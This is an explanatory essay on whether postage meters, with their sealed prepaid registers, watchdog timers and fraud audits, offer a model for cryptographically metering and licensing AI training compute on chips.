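# Postage Meters as a Model for Metering AI Training Compute, and What a Cryptographic Reset Requires

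## Postage meters, AI training compute and the idea of a prepaid balance

A postage meter is a machine that prints proof of payment on envelopes, so a firm that sends many letters doesn't need stamps. The firm buys credit in advance, which the meter holds as a balance. The meter subtracts the price of each letter as it prints, and stops when the balance can't cover the next one. The printed mark is called an indicium (plural indicia), and the postal service accepts it as it would a stamp. The meter sits in the firm's mailroom, where no postal clerk supervises it.

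People who want governments to be able to limit the training of powerful AI systems have proposed a similar mechanism for AI chips. A chip would hold an approved amount of use, count it down, and halt at zero until an authorized party granted more. Postal services have spent about a century putting meters in the hands of customers who would gain from a wrong count, so their experience is worth studying.

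Postal metering involves three parties. The operator holds and uses the meter. The provider is the authorised company that makes the meter, leases it out, tops it up and inspects it. The verifier is whoever relies on the count, which for mail is the postal service. *Postage Meters (Postage Evidencing Systems)*, a now-archived 2004 rule of the United States Postal Service (USPS), kept these roles separate. The operator needed a USPS licence and could only lease a meter. The provider, one of six authorised companies, owned its meters and was responsible for them from distribution to destruction. USPS could examine any meter on request, and could revoke a licence if the operator failed to keep control of the meter or left it unused for 12 months.

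With AI chips, the operator would be the company running the data centre, and the verifier would be a regulator or another state that had signed a treaty. The provider's role is harder to assign. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) leaves open who should approve chip use but advises against letting chipmakers decide, because they have a conflict of interest. Chipmakers could still deliver the approvals.

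Britain introduced postage stamps in 1840, but by the end of the century bulk mailers found them unsatisfactory, and the postage meter was invented as an alternative. *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, credits the invention to Josef Baumann in 1889 and dates the first commercial use to Norway in 1903. In the United States, Arthur Pitney and Walter Bowes won approval for a meter in 1920 and built a large business on it. These early machines kept the balance in a mechanical counter behind a physical seal. Customers periodically took their meters to the post office, where a clerk read the counter and reset it. Much of the protection against fraud came from the local post office, which knew its customers and could check the date and serial number on their mail. In 1979 Pitney Bowes began selling credit by telephone, at first in units of $500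 and from 1981 in any amount. Meters that use cryptography to protect each indicium, or printed postage mark, were introduced in the United States in 2000, in Germany and Britain in 2004, and in Canada in 2006.

Long before postage meters, James Watt licensed his steam-engine patents using a sealed counter that recorded an engine's revolutions. His inspectors read the counters from time to time and billed customers for royalties on work the engines had already done. With a prepaid balance, no debt builds up because the machine stops when the balance runs out. Watt could collect his royalties late, but a regulator who learns of a forbidden training run from last month's readings is too late to prevent it because the model already exists.

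### Training compute and the case for counting it

An AI model learns from data during training, which consists of an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps. These are usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total for a whole run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as go-betweens for regulators, estimates it by multiplying the peak speed of the chips by the time they are available and by the share of that peak they are assumed to reach. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of peak, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

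Lawmakers already set thresholds at totals of that size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade.

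The case for governing AI through its chips starts from the fact that chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and trained models are files that people can easily copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, base their argument on four properties that more or less follow from this difference. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a supplier can keep them from a particular customer. Compute is quantifiable. Finally, only a few companies can make the chips. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC dominates fabrication, and ASML supplies essential machinery. O'Gara and colleagues add that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them could leave nearly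 all other computing unaffected.

Ordinary chips are a poor substitute for AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful "decentralised" training run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and that run still used AI chips, spread across several locations. The same essay cites an estimate that training one frontier model on linked phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's supply of them.

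Quantifiability matters most for a meter, but it is the most doubtful of the four properties. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be easily measured, reported and verified. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, gives reason to doubt that it can be easily verified. The EU, US and UK approaches all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and none had an independent technical means of checking them. The company that runs the chips can measure computing power fairly easily, but a trusted meter would also have to let a suspicious outsider confirm the measurement, which is hard.

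The same problem arises in commerce. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), which proposes a standard unit for selling AI use, rejects estimated FLOP because the buyer cannot verify them: "A volume measure works only if both sides can check the ruler."

Even an accurate count would have limits as a policy tool. Sastry and colleagues note that better algorithms and hardware weaken compute controls over time, and that some narrow models could be dangerous while needing little compute. They also warn about risks to privacy and about concentrating power in whoever controls the chips, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing from such controls. A compute meter is therefore a tool for very large training runs, and the case for it weakens if dangerous models can be trained without them.

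### The cryptographic tools

A balance stored on someone else's premises needs protection against forged credit and false reports. Postage meters and chip proposals use much the same standard tools to provide it.

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that holder and hasn't been altered since. The public key can't be used to sign messages. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore wires only the public key into the chip, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret that could be used to forge a licence.

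A message authentication code, or MAC, does a similar job with one secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation to see whether the tags match. A MAC takes less computation than a signature, but anyone who can check one can also forge one, so the sender and receiver have to trust each other with the key. Postal services started with signatures and then began moving to MACs, because major sorting offices handle thousands of items a minute, signatures take a lot of computation to check, and the checking usually happens later in central batches anyway. According to *Monitoring and Metering*, a two-digit MAC is enough to expose systematic abuse before it becomes significant.

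A two-digit code would be far too weak for chips, because a random guess succeeds about once in a hundred tries. Those odds are good enough for the post office, since a mail fraudster has to get past the check thousands of times to make real money. With chips, a single forged message could unlock a month of a data centre's work. Two rival states also could not comfortably share a secret key that allowed either to forge the other's messages.

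Secure boot protects the code that does the counting. When a device powers on, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, and does not start if the check fails. This blocks firmware that the operator has altered, but not an old version that the manufacturer signed and that lacks the metering code or contains a known flaw.

To do that, the device needs a monotonic counter, a stored number that the hardware allows to rise but never to fall. The chip keeps the lowest acceptable firmware version in such a counter and rejects anything older. Petrie's 2024 design would use the same kind of counter to guard against replay, in which someone presents an old, genuine message again to obtain its effect twice. A signature does not protect against this, because the signature on a replayed message is still valid.

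Attestation sends information the other way, from the device to an outside party. The chip signs facts about itself, such as its firmware version or a counter reading, with its own private key. The manufacturer records which public key belongs to which chip, so a verifier can be confident that a particular chip produced a report. But if the counting circuit miscounts, the chip will still sign the wrong number.

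Most of this technology is already in commercial use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found many of the necessary features on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. It also cautions that manufacturers do not typically design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. This matters for a meter because its operator has that access.

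### Two meanings of "reset"

Postal writers use "reset" for two different operations, and the 2004 USPS rule contains both. Usually the word means a top-up, which adds postage value to a meter in service. A top-up raises the descending register, the counter that holds the unspent balance, and does not change the ascending register, which holds the total the meter has ever printed.

The same rule also uses "resetting" for a provider returning the ascending register to zero, either while servicing a meter between customers or when the register reaches its maximum. This is reinitialisation, which erases the running total that a top-up preserves. USPS required every meter to be reset at least once every three months, but this meant a top-up, and it accepted a "zero value reset" that added no money. A reader who took "reset" to mean reinitialisation would wrongly conclude that the running total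 had to be erased each time.

Engineers also call restarting a chip a reset, which adds to the confusion. In both of Petrie's designs, the unspent allowance disappears when the chip loses power. A postage meter that did the same would erase postage its user had already paid for. A cryptographic reset is a top-up rather than an erasure, and the device accepts it only after checking an authenticated message.

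### How far the comparison has gone in print

The closest published proposal to a prepaid meter for AI is offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds an unspent signed licence for a set amount of use. Petrie credits the idea to Aarne and colleagues and to Kulp and colleagues. Ansari classes on-chip metering as still needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

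Offline licensing did not come from postage meters. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp and Petrie, name as close relatives secure boot and Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme in which customers buy licences to unlock chip functions. CNAS compares operating licences for chips to the product licences that unlock proprietary software.

No author appears to have compared metering AI compute to the postage meter, though writers on the wider subject have used other analogies. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to uranium. Ansari takes International Atomic Energy Agency inspections as the standard of security to aim for, under which tampering must leave evidence but hardware need not be unbreakable. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) treats compute as a countable quantity, like emissions in a carbon market, and *Toward a Global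 Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes renewable licences as a "pause button". *The Graded Kilobyte* mentions the electricity customer's meter, but is about pricing.

The postage meter matches the proposal more closely than most of the other analogies do. Uranium and carbon permits offer little guidance on protecting a running balance on the premises of someone with a motive to falsify it. *Monitoring and Metering* treats this situation as normal for metering, where attackers have custody of most of the equipment, and counts the digital postage meter among the successes. But each unit of postage spent leaves a printed envelope that passes through the verifier's own sorting office, while a floating-point operation on a chip leaves nothing comparable to inspect.

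## What the postal specifications require of the sealed registers

A prepaid meter works only if its operator can't change the numbers inside it. USPS's *Performance Criteria for Information-Based Indicia and Security Architecture*, a draft dated 23 February 2000, sets out in detail how a digital meter should protect those numbers. It covers what USPS called open systems, in which the customer prints postage from an ordinary computer and printer. USPS wrote parallel criteria for closed systems, the self-contained machines that most people would recognise as postage meters. Open systems are the more useful comparison for AI chips, because the equipment around the sealed part belongs to the operator.

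These criteria are no longer in force. USPS's *Notice of Intelligent Mail Indicia Performance Criteria* (2013) announced a single four-volume document to replace both the open and the closed criteria, which were then about ten years old and had changed little. The new criteria are not public. In an April 2020 rule, *Authorization To Manufacture and Distribute Postage Evidencing Systems*, USPS agreed to an industry request to show them to would-be providers only after they sign a non-disclosure agreement. Another rule that December required that systems built to the old criteria be withdrawn by the end of 2024, because the new criteria brought more detailed and frequent transaction data and stronger security. Quadient, a provider, tells customers in *The Comprehensive Guide to USPS® Intelligent Mail Indicia* that certain older meters have until the end of 2027. The 2000 draft is a good guide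 to how USPS thought about the registers, but its exact figures may be out of date.

### The sealed device and the host computer

The design centres on the postal security device, a tamper-resistant hardware module that holds both registers and the private key that signs each indicium. It also contains a clock and a watchdog timer, which stops the device unless the provider has audited it recently. USPS did not allow the module to do anything except produce postage, and had to approve the contents of every message the module signed. A general-purpose signing device would have been risky because an operator could have used it to sign a forged indicium disguised as another document.

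The customer's computer runs the host software, which takes the user's instructions, checks the address, lays out the envelope and drives the printer. The host may read both register values from the device and display them to show customers how much they have left, but it cannot change them. USPS included this rule in its requirements for both the device and the host, which "has no role in register management". Providers could choose their own technology for the registers, as long as even "a sophisticated, knowledgeable attacker" could not change the values.

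The registers count money in tenths of a cent. The ascending register takes up five bytes and runs to $999,999,999.999, while the descending register takes up four bytes and runs to $999,999.999. Their sum may not exceed $1 billion. If the ascending register reaches its maximum, the device must stop producing indicia, so the register can't roll over to zero.

*Manufacture, Distribution, and Use of Postal Security Devices and Information-Based Indicia* (1998), a USPS proposed rule for the same programme, proposed a much lower initial cap of $500 on the descending register, to apply until the agency had collected data on reliability and security. The cap limited how much credit any one device could hold before anyone knew how well the seals would work.

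### One printing operation

Suppose a meter has printed $1,200 of postage in its life and has $50 left. The ascending register holds 1,200 and the descending register holds 50. Their sum, 1,250, is the control total, which is all the credit ever loaded into the meter.

The host sends the device a request for $20 of postage. The device returns an error if the amount is outside the minimum and maximum it may print on one item. Otherwise, it compares the amount with the balance in the descending register. If the balance were only $10, the device would reject the request and leave both registers unchanged. Since the balance is $50, the device raises the ascending register to $1,220 and lowers the descending register to $30, which leaves the control total at $1,250.

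The device signs only after changing the registers. The signature covers the postage, the date, the destination, the device's serial number, both register values and several other fields. The device passes the register values and the signature to the host, which assembles the indicium and sends it to the printer.

USPS did not explain why the device had to update its registers before signing, but this order protects the postal service from loss. If the power fails between the two steps, the customer is charged for postage they never receive, and the 1998 proposal made the provider responsible for postage lost through malfunctions. If the device signed first, a power failure before the registers changed could release a valid indicium that the meter had never charged for, which would give operators a reason to cause such failures.

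The printed barcode includes both register values, so every envelope carries a signed reading of its meter. A verifier can add the two values from one envelope to get the control total. With a series of envelopes from the same meter, the verifier can also check that the ascending register rises by exactly the postage on each piece. A larger increase would suggest that the scanners missed an item.

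The sealed device does not control the printer, however. Its registers count the indicia it has signed, but the host could in principle print one of them many times. USPS required the host software to print each indicium only once and to check its own programs for modifications. These rules are weaker than the ones the device enforces, because the host runs on the customer's computer, where somebody could also change the program that does the checking.

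### When the totals do not balance

Printing postage moves value from one register to the other, so it never changes the control total, while a top-up raises the total by a known amount. The provider can therefore calculate the expected total without knowing how much postage the customer has used since the last top-up. The device also uses the total to reject old top-up messages.

According to *Monitoring and Metering*, a postage meter locks up if its registers fail to balance, and only inspectors can then get into it. The 2000 criteria require the device to abandon a top-up and notify the host if the control total in the message differs from the sum of its registers, but they contain no general requirement to lock. The lock-up presumably comes from the criteria for other meters or from the manufacturers' own designs.

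After the example meter prints the parcel's postage, one register holds 1,220 and the other holds 30. If a fault or an intruder changes the 30 to 80, the sum becomes 1,300, which is $50 more than anyone has paid in. The meter can't detect whether the cause was an accident or fraud. Locking it stops an honest customer from using it until an inspector arrives, but if it kept working, it might print postage against credit that does not exist.

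This check would miss a change that moved both registers by the same amount in opposite directions. If the descending register rose to 80 while the ascending register fell to 1,170, the sum would still be 1,250. Such a change returns the meter to an earlier state, which has the same control total because ordinary spending doesn't alter it. The rule that the ascending register only rises protects against this, together with evidence outside the device. For example, envelopes already in the post would show 1,220, which a meter reading 1,170 could not have printed.

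Some of that outside evidence comes from the host's log. USPS required the log to record each indicium, top-up and audit, along with the register values. The host had to send new entries to the provider every time it connected, and the provider had to pass them to USPS once each postal accounting period. Because the log sat on the customer's computer, USPS required that it be designed to keep users from editing it directly. A log entry is weaker evidence than an envelope, because the envelope reaches the postal service with a signature on it.

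### Starting the accounts again

A new device starts with both registers at zero and a serial number that the provider writes into its permanent memory. The provider must then disable the software that set these values so the customer can't run it.

The provider may reinitialise a device, setting its registers back to zero, only while the device is in its possession. It must assign a new serial number and report the old one to USPS as a scrapped device, so for accounting purposes the device becomes a new meter. If the device kept its old serial number, envelopes printed before and after the reset could carry the same ascending register values, and nobody could tell from those values where an envelope belonged in the meter's history.

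A software upgrade gives the device a new model number, and moving the device to another customer requires the provider to load new customer data. Neither permits a change to the registers or the serial number, so the running total stays with the device from one customer to the next unless the provider formally closes the device's accounts.

The draft contradicts itself about refunds. Customers who give up a meter can claim the full unspent balance. The device signs the refund request, sets its descending register to zero and makes its watchdog timer expire, so the refund is its last transaction. Another clause says the device must not be able to zero either register except during initialisation or reinitialisation, when the provider has it. But the customer starts the refund through the host computer, before returning the device. USPS probably meant the refund to be an exception. A refund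 is also the only routine event that lowers the control total, as the last row below shows for the example meter.

| Event | Ascending register | Descending register | Control total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting position | $1,200 | $50 | $1,250 |
| Print $20 of postage | $1,220 | $30 | $1,250 |
| Request $40 of postage (refused) | $1,220 | $30 | $1,250 |
| Top up by $100 | $1,220 | $130 | $1,350 |
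| Refund the balance and retire the device | $1,220 | $0 | $1,220 |

### The watchdog timer and the device audit

A customer with a large balance may not need a top-up for months, and during that time the provider might have no contact with the meter. The watchdog timer forces contact. The provider sets it to between 1 and 366 days when it authorises the device for a customer. The device subtracts one each day and stops creating indicia when the timer reaches zero. It keeps its memory, so the customer still has the remaining credit but can't use it.

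To restart the timer, the device produces an audit message, which the host forwards to the provider. The provider authenticates the message and checks whether the registers and other data still make sense. If both checks pass, it returns a response. The device verifies that the response is genuine before resetting the timer to its full value. If verification fails, the device discards the response and reports an error. USPS let each provider decide the contents of the audit message, provided they were enough to reveal inconsistencies inside the device. The audit entry in the host's log had to include the device's identity, both registers and the control total.

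With this arrangement, the provider does not need to reach a meter to stop it. The meter stops when its timer runs out, even if the operator cuts the connection. If the meter instead needed a shutdown command to stop, an operator could keep it running by cutting the connection.

If the timer were set to one day, a provider would notice problems quickly, but a short communications failure could halt a firm's mail. Setting it to 366 days would tolerate long failures but let an altered meter keep printing for up to a year. In its 1998 proposal, USPS required an audit at least once every three months. It made providers responsible for the audits and said it might sometimes take part in or review them.

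The timer also depends on the device's clock. USPS required a battery, or an approved alternative, that could keep the clock running for at least five years, and a warning when the battery ran low. It also required a way to correct the clock but did not specify who could use it. Anyone who can set the date back may be able to postpone an audit, so the clock needs protection much as the registers do.

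The device also has a signing certificate, which authenticates its public key and expires after three years. The host must then block everything except obtaining a new certificate. This rule depends on host software that the customer controls, whereas the sealed device itself enforces the watchdog timer.

### The response to tampering

A device that detects tampering must disable itself until USPS has physically inspected it. Both registers must keep the values they held when the device detected the tampering, but USPS required a way to erase any cryptographic keys the device stored unencrypted.

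This difference follows from what each item is for. The device can't produce valid postage without its signing key, so erasing the key protects the postal service if someone has opened the case. Erasing the registers, however, would destroy the record of how much postage the meter had printed and the evidence of what the customer was still owed. Under the 1998 proposal, inspectors could arrive unannounced to examine a suspect device and take it to a laboratory, leaving a receipt. The customer's balance would move to a replacement device unless there was reason to think the credit was fraudulent.

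For physical protection, USPS relied on FIPS 140-1, a US federal standard that graded cryptographic modules from level 1, the lowest, to level 4. The postal security device had to meet level 2 overall, level 3 for physical security, and level 4 for protection against environmental failure, which mainly concerns abnormal voltages and temperatures that an attacker might use to make a circuit malfunction.

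The criteria turned these levels into construction rules. A device with several chips in its own case needed a strong, opaque, non-removable enclosure, with tamper detection covering all of it. Ventilation holes needed a barrier to probes, such as a 90-degree bend. The circuits that respond to tampering and erase keys had to be active whenever the device held keys. The device could handle extreme conditions by shutting down or erasing its keys, or the manufacturer could show by testing that it withstood them.

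An accredited laboratory had to test the device against the federal standard and every attack procedure known to USPS, including those the standard left out. The addition was sensible because a fixed standard may not cover newer attacks. The draft is less consistent on access control, where a table accepts level 2 as the minimum but a later clause refers to level 4.

USPS chose these levels to protect postage revenue, so level 3 may not be enough for a chip whose operator could be a large company or a state.

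### What the regulation requires of providers today

A sealed register is of limited use if the company that services it is careless or dishonest. USPS addresses this risk in a public regulation, *Authorization to Manufacture and Distribute Postage Evidencing Systems* (39 CFR Part 501), which sets out the duties of providers and leaves the technical details of the device to the restricted criteria.

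Many of these duties concern custody. As under the 2004 rule, the provider owns the meters it leases out. It must record, by serial number, every movement of each meter from manufacture to scrapping, and the reading of the ascending register each time the meter enters or leaves service. Meters travel by Registered Mail unless USPS approves another secure carrier. Any work that gives access to a meter's internal components must take place in an approved facility under the provider's direct control. The provider has ten days to report a lost or stolen meter. It also needs approval for how, when and where it destroys a meter, and USPS may send someone to watch.

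The registers are still used in routine supervision. To request a top-up through the remote resetting system, a customer must supply the meter's serial number and both register readings. Providers must also inspect meters on an approved schedule. If a provider misses an inspection, USPS may require it to disable top-ups for that meter, which will then stop when its balance runs out. The regulation keeps the old principle that a meter should not run indefinitely without a check, although the current settings of any watchdog timer are not public.

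The providers' own computer systems need checking too, since they create the credit. An independent audit firm must examine the provider's controls and data at least once a year, at the provider's expense, and report to USPS by 15 August. The provider then has until the end of September to fix any weaknesses the auditors find.

A provider must tell USPS of any security weakness in its systems within 24 hours of discovering it. The same duty covers suspected abuse by customers or the provider's own employees, and test results for meters it supplies to foreign postal services. A provider that fails to report is liable for the resulting losses from the date it knew or should have known of the weakness, which counters the commercial incentive to keep quiet about flaws in meters it leases. Even after approval, the provider needs written permission for any change to the system, and USPS can suspend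 or revoke the provider's authorisation if the system puts postal revenue at unacceptable risk.

USPS may also inspect providers' facilities without notice, including those abroad. If "political or other impediments" prevent an inspection in a foreign country, USPS may suspend its approval of the work done there. The provider therefore bears the risk that a government will keep inspectors out, and USPS can suspend approval without proving that anything is wrong at the site. This works because a provider cannot do business without USPS approval.

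The current regulation defines a postage meter as a system whose security device is in the same place as the printing. PC Postage, the computer-based kind, does its accounting away from the printer. The 2000 draft already allowed a provider to keep the security device at its own site, and the current definition makes remote accounting the rule for computer-based postage. Keeping the balance elsewhere avoids much of the difficulty of guarding a register on the customer's premises, but the customer then depends on a connection to the remote account. For chips, the sealed local register remains the relevant model where the operator must be able to work without such a connection.

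All these rules show only what USPS required. The 2000 document is a draft, and it left important matters, such as how to authenticate top-ups, for each provider to propose and USPS to approve. It can't show whether the devices in service met the criteria, whether providers acted on the audit messages they received, or how much fraud occurred despite the seals.

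## What audits found when postage meters were in use

In September 1993 the US Postmaster General told reporters that postage meter fraud could be costing USPS $100 million a year or more. Senator David Pryor then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, how long the fraud had been going on and what had allowed it. GAO's *Postage Meters* (1994) is probably the fullest public account of how meters performed in use. It covers mechanical and early electronic meters, which printed an ordinary inked mark and had no signing keys, so it provides evidence about sealed registers and the people who checked them, but not about the cryptography that came later.

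### How GAO studied the fraud

GAO conducted its audit from November 1993 to April 1994. Its auditors analysed computer records of the fraud cases that the Postal Inspection Service, the law-enforcement arm of USPS, had closed since 1985, and read the investigators' files on 11 of the most significant. They also interviewed the officials who approved meters and the crime laboratory staff who examined suspect ones, and observed work at a large mail-processing centre. Of the four meter providers, they interviewed only Pitney Bowes, which had made about 88 per cent of the meters in use. Postalia, a small competitor, later complained about this. The audit's method could not measure fraud that investigators had missed.

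About 1.4 million meters were in use in November 1993. They brought in about $21 billion that year, or 46 per cent of postage revenue. Since 1985 the Inspection Service had closed 132 fraud cases, with 50 convictions and documented losses of about $25 million. Another 28 cases were still open and might add $11 million in losses. USPS judged that 636,000 of the meters in use were vulnerable to tampering, and about 83,000 other meters were unaccounted for. Courts had ordered about $9 million in fines and restitution since fiscal 1987, but only about $1 million had been paid.

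The five largest cases, which all involved tampering, accounted for about $24 million of the $25 million in documented fraud, and the other 127 closed cases accounted for roughly $1 million. Four of the five involved the R-Line, a mechanical Pitney Bowes meter that very large mailers had used for over 40 years. The largest fraud cost USPS more than $15 million and ran from 1979 to 1985 at a company that handled mail for a city government and other businesses.

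### The fraud that lasted 17 years

One company leased ten R-Line meters from Pitney Bowes and hired a former Pitney Bowes employee to top them up illegally. Nobody caught it from 1972 until 1989. The former employee still had the tools for opening and resealing meters, which should have been tightly controlled. Anyone with those tools could top up a meter much as a postal clerk did, but without paying USPS.

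The Inspection Service estimated that the company avoided $3 million in postage between 1984 and 1989, but it could not estimate the amount for the 12 years before that. A court sentenced one person to 34 months in prison and ordered restitution of $1.6 million.

By the early 1990s, the rules required providers to inspect every meter twice a year. If the same rule applied throughout the fraud, each of the ten meters should have had more than 30 inspections, which either did not take place or found nothing wrong. The case also shows a weakness in how USPS controlled top-ups, because the physical tools used to add credit kept working after their holder had left the company.

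### Why the controls failed together

The registers, seals, keys and inspections depended on one another. The registers were reliable only if nobody could reach them, which the seals and keys were meant to prevent. Inspectors checked for tampering largely by reading the registers and looking at the seal, so someone who got inside a meter and left the outside looking normal had defeated the inspection as well. GAO found that tampering might leave no readily identifiable sign, and that sometimes even a laboratory could not detect it.

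Control of the meter keys was poor. Five kinds of key opened all 1.4 million meters, and two of them opened the 88 per cent made by Pitney Bowes. USPS offices nominally held about 129,000 keys. When inspectors audited 57 post offices in New England, they found that 92 of the 285 keys were missing. The lead seals also gave poor protection, because anyone could buy them commercially and replace one without leaving a trace.

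Postal staff were also supposed to check a sample of metered mail every quarter. In 1990 the Inspection Service reviewed 24 of the largest mail-processing facilities and found that 11 did the checks as prescribed, nine did them sometimes and four never did them. Even a diligent clerk had little chance of catching misuse, because a good counterfeit mark looks genuine to the naked eye and many real marks were illegible. To spot a missing meter, the clerk had to look up a seven-digit number in a printed list of about 83,000. The list was also unreliable. In New York, inspectors found that some meters listed as lost were still in use and their operators were still buying postage for them.

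According to Inspection Service officials, the quarterly checks had not uncovered any known fraud. Investigations generally began with a tip from a current or former employee of the company involved. One scheme was discovered because the owner bragged about it in a local bar.

Above all, USPS lacked an independent count of mail to compare with the meters' counts, a check known as reconciliation. It could not reconcile the counts for any customer or for the system as a whole, because it had no data linking the volume of mail it handled to the postage it had sold. If a company posted a million letters and paid for half of them, no USPS record would show the gap. GAO observed that the other controls mattered more without reconciliation, but those controls had failed.

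By the end of 1989 the Inspection Service had completed about 60 investigations and told managers that the meter controls were inadequate, but USPS did not set up a task force until 1991. The task force found that one director and five staff ran the whole programme, and all of them had other duties. Officials told GAO that top managers had not wanted to inconvenience customers and had thought the controls cost-effective, since few documented cases involved large losses. This reasoning was circular, because weak controls were one reason so few cases were documented.

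Providers had little incentive to do better. USPS tested new meters mainly for durability, so providers focused on that too. Ascom Hasler, another small provider, also blamed the leasing system. Operators could usually cancel a lease with 90 days' notice, so if Pitney Bowes introduced a better meter, they might return old ones whose cost it had long since recovered. Ascom Hasler and Postalia both accused Pitney Bowes of using its patents to keep more secure meters off the market. Ascom Hasler was fighting Pitney Bowes in a patent suit at the time, and GAO did not investigate the accusation. The argument about leasing is plausible whether or not the accusation was true. USPS wanted providers to own their meters so that someone would be responsible for them, but ownership also gave providers a reason to keep old meters in service.

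### What "known losses" leaves out

Besides the Postmaster General's figure of $100 million, USPS also estimated in 1993, from its data on mail volume and revenue, that fraud could be costing as much as $171 million a year. The two figures equal about 0.5 and 0.8 per cent of meter revenue. Officials admitted that they lacked the data to determine total losses accurately, and GAO's auditors could not find adequate data either.

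Pitney Bowes responded with a much lower estimate of losses. It divided the $36 million in closed and open cases by nine years of revenue at $20 billion a year, which gave a loss rate below 0.02 percent. It concluded that metered mail was among the most secure revenue collection systems in existence.

The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only reported frauds. It leaves out any scheme whose employees kept quiet, any counterfeit that passed as genuine, and parts of the frauds that investigators did find, such as the first 12 years of the 17-year case. GAO replied that it would be unwise to assume the only losses were those already identified. That does not confirm the higher estimates, however. USPS's estimate of $100 million a year is about 25 times the annual average of the known losses, and the record does not show where actual losses fell between or beyond those two figures.

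Pitney Bowes argued more convincingly that few of its customers were likely to cheat. About three-quarters of its 555,000 vulnerable meters belonged to small businesses that printed less than $6 of postage a day, and it counted fewer than 2,700 high-risk customers. GAO responded that most documented cases involved small businesses. Both claims can be true, because a few large frauds accounted for most of the money lost. If the aim is to protect revenue, this supports Pitney Bowes's view that the largest mailers deserve the most attention.

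Pitney Bowes and GAO also disagreed about how much risk the 83,000 missing meters posed. Pitney Bowes said the list of missing meters had built up over more than 70 years, and that many entries were clerical errors or meters lost in fires and floods. It considered only 3,025 of them high-risk. GAO pointed to a fraud of more than $2.9 million that used six meters from the list, and noted that the list had grown by over 30,000 entries in five years.

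Sources kept repeating the $100 million estimate after 1994, but its meaning changed. GAO's *Postal Service Controls Over Postage Meters* (1996), a follow-up letter, said losses could be "as high as" $100 million, although the Postmaster General had said that much or more. *Cryptographic Postage Indicia* (Tygar, Yee and Heintze, 1996) put the figure at "substantially more than" $100 million, citing a September 1993 newspaper article. Route Fifty's *USPS will use a PKI to manage electronic postage* (1998) quoted officials who put it at about $100 million. None of these sources describes a new measurement, so they should not count as independent confirmation of the 1993 estimate.

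### Bribed postal staff

GAO's categories of fraud were tampering with a meter, counterfeiting its mark, using a lost or stolen meter, and exploiting a faulty one. *Monitoring and Metering* reports that Tygar, Yee and Heintze, in a threat analysis for USPS, found that bribery was a bigger problem than any of these, with bulk mailers bribing postal employees to let truckloads of unpaid mail into the system. A large mailer who cheats is likely to make postal staff suspicious, and so may be tempted to offer them a share.

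The public evidence for this finding is thin. The paper that Tygar and colleagues published in 1996 does not mention bribery, and its only comment on postal employees is that they often fail to recognise signs of tampering. USPS stated in a Federal Register notice (2000) that all major meter fraud cases had involved physical tampering. But its records contain only the cases that came to light, and a bribed employee might otherwise have reported the fraud. A case can also involve both bribery and tampering. The public evidence does not show which of the two cost USPS more. If bribery was common, better seals would have done little to stop it, because a dishonest clerk can accept mail whatever the meter has recorded.

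### The 1995 rules

In January 1995, USPS called the extent of meter fraud "unknowable" in a proposed rule, *Manufacture, Distribution, and Use of Postage Meters*. The rule reported 16 fraud cases in the previous two years, with losses of more than $16 million. That is about $8 million a year, compared with less than $3 million a year for the cases closed between 1985 and 1993. Fraud may have been growing, but USPS was also looking harder for it, and some cases may appear in both totals.

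Until then, USPS had relied on providers to report weak meters voluntarily. It had absorbed the losses even when a provider knew of a defect and did not report it. USPS now judged voluntary reporting unsatisfactory because outside sources had told it of weaknesses and abuses that it should have heard about earlier.

USPS adopted most of the proposal in June 1995. Providers had 21 days to report any potential security weakness and another 45 days to follow up in writing. They had to report suspected abuse as well as proven defects. The duty also covered meters that a provider leased only abroad, because models often shared components. The rule made providers liable for losses from weaknesses they failed to report, and they still are. The reporting deadline is now 24 hours.

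Commenters on the proposal objected that it would flood USPS with inconclusive reports. One wanted to report only design flaws that its own tests had confirmed, and to exclude what ordinary employees knew. USPS refused, because field staff saw meters in use and were often the best source. Another objection was that USPS had no legal power to punish providers. USPS answered that it sought only to recover its losses, which made the payments a remedy and not a penalty. This limited the deterrent, because a provider would owe only losses that USPS could document, and USPS had just said that it could not know the extent of the fraud.

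The old inspection schedule had also broken down. Some providers had not managed to inspect every meter twice a year, so USPS proposed to match the frequency to the risk:

| Kind of meter | Proposed inspection by the provider |
|---|---|
| Mechanical, attached to a mailing machine, high-volume operator | Every three months |
| Mechanical, attached to a mailing machine, other operators | Every six months |
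| Mechanical, stand-alone | Once a year |
| Electronic, attached to a mailing machine, topped up by hand, high-volume operator | Every six months |
| All other electronic meters | Once a year |

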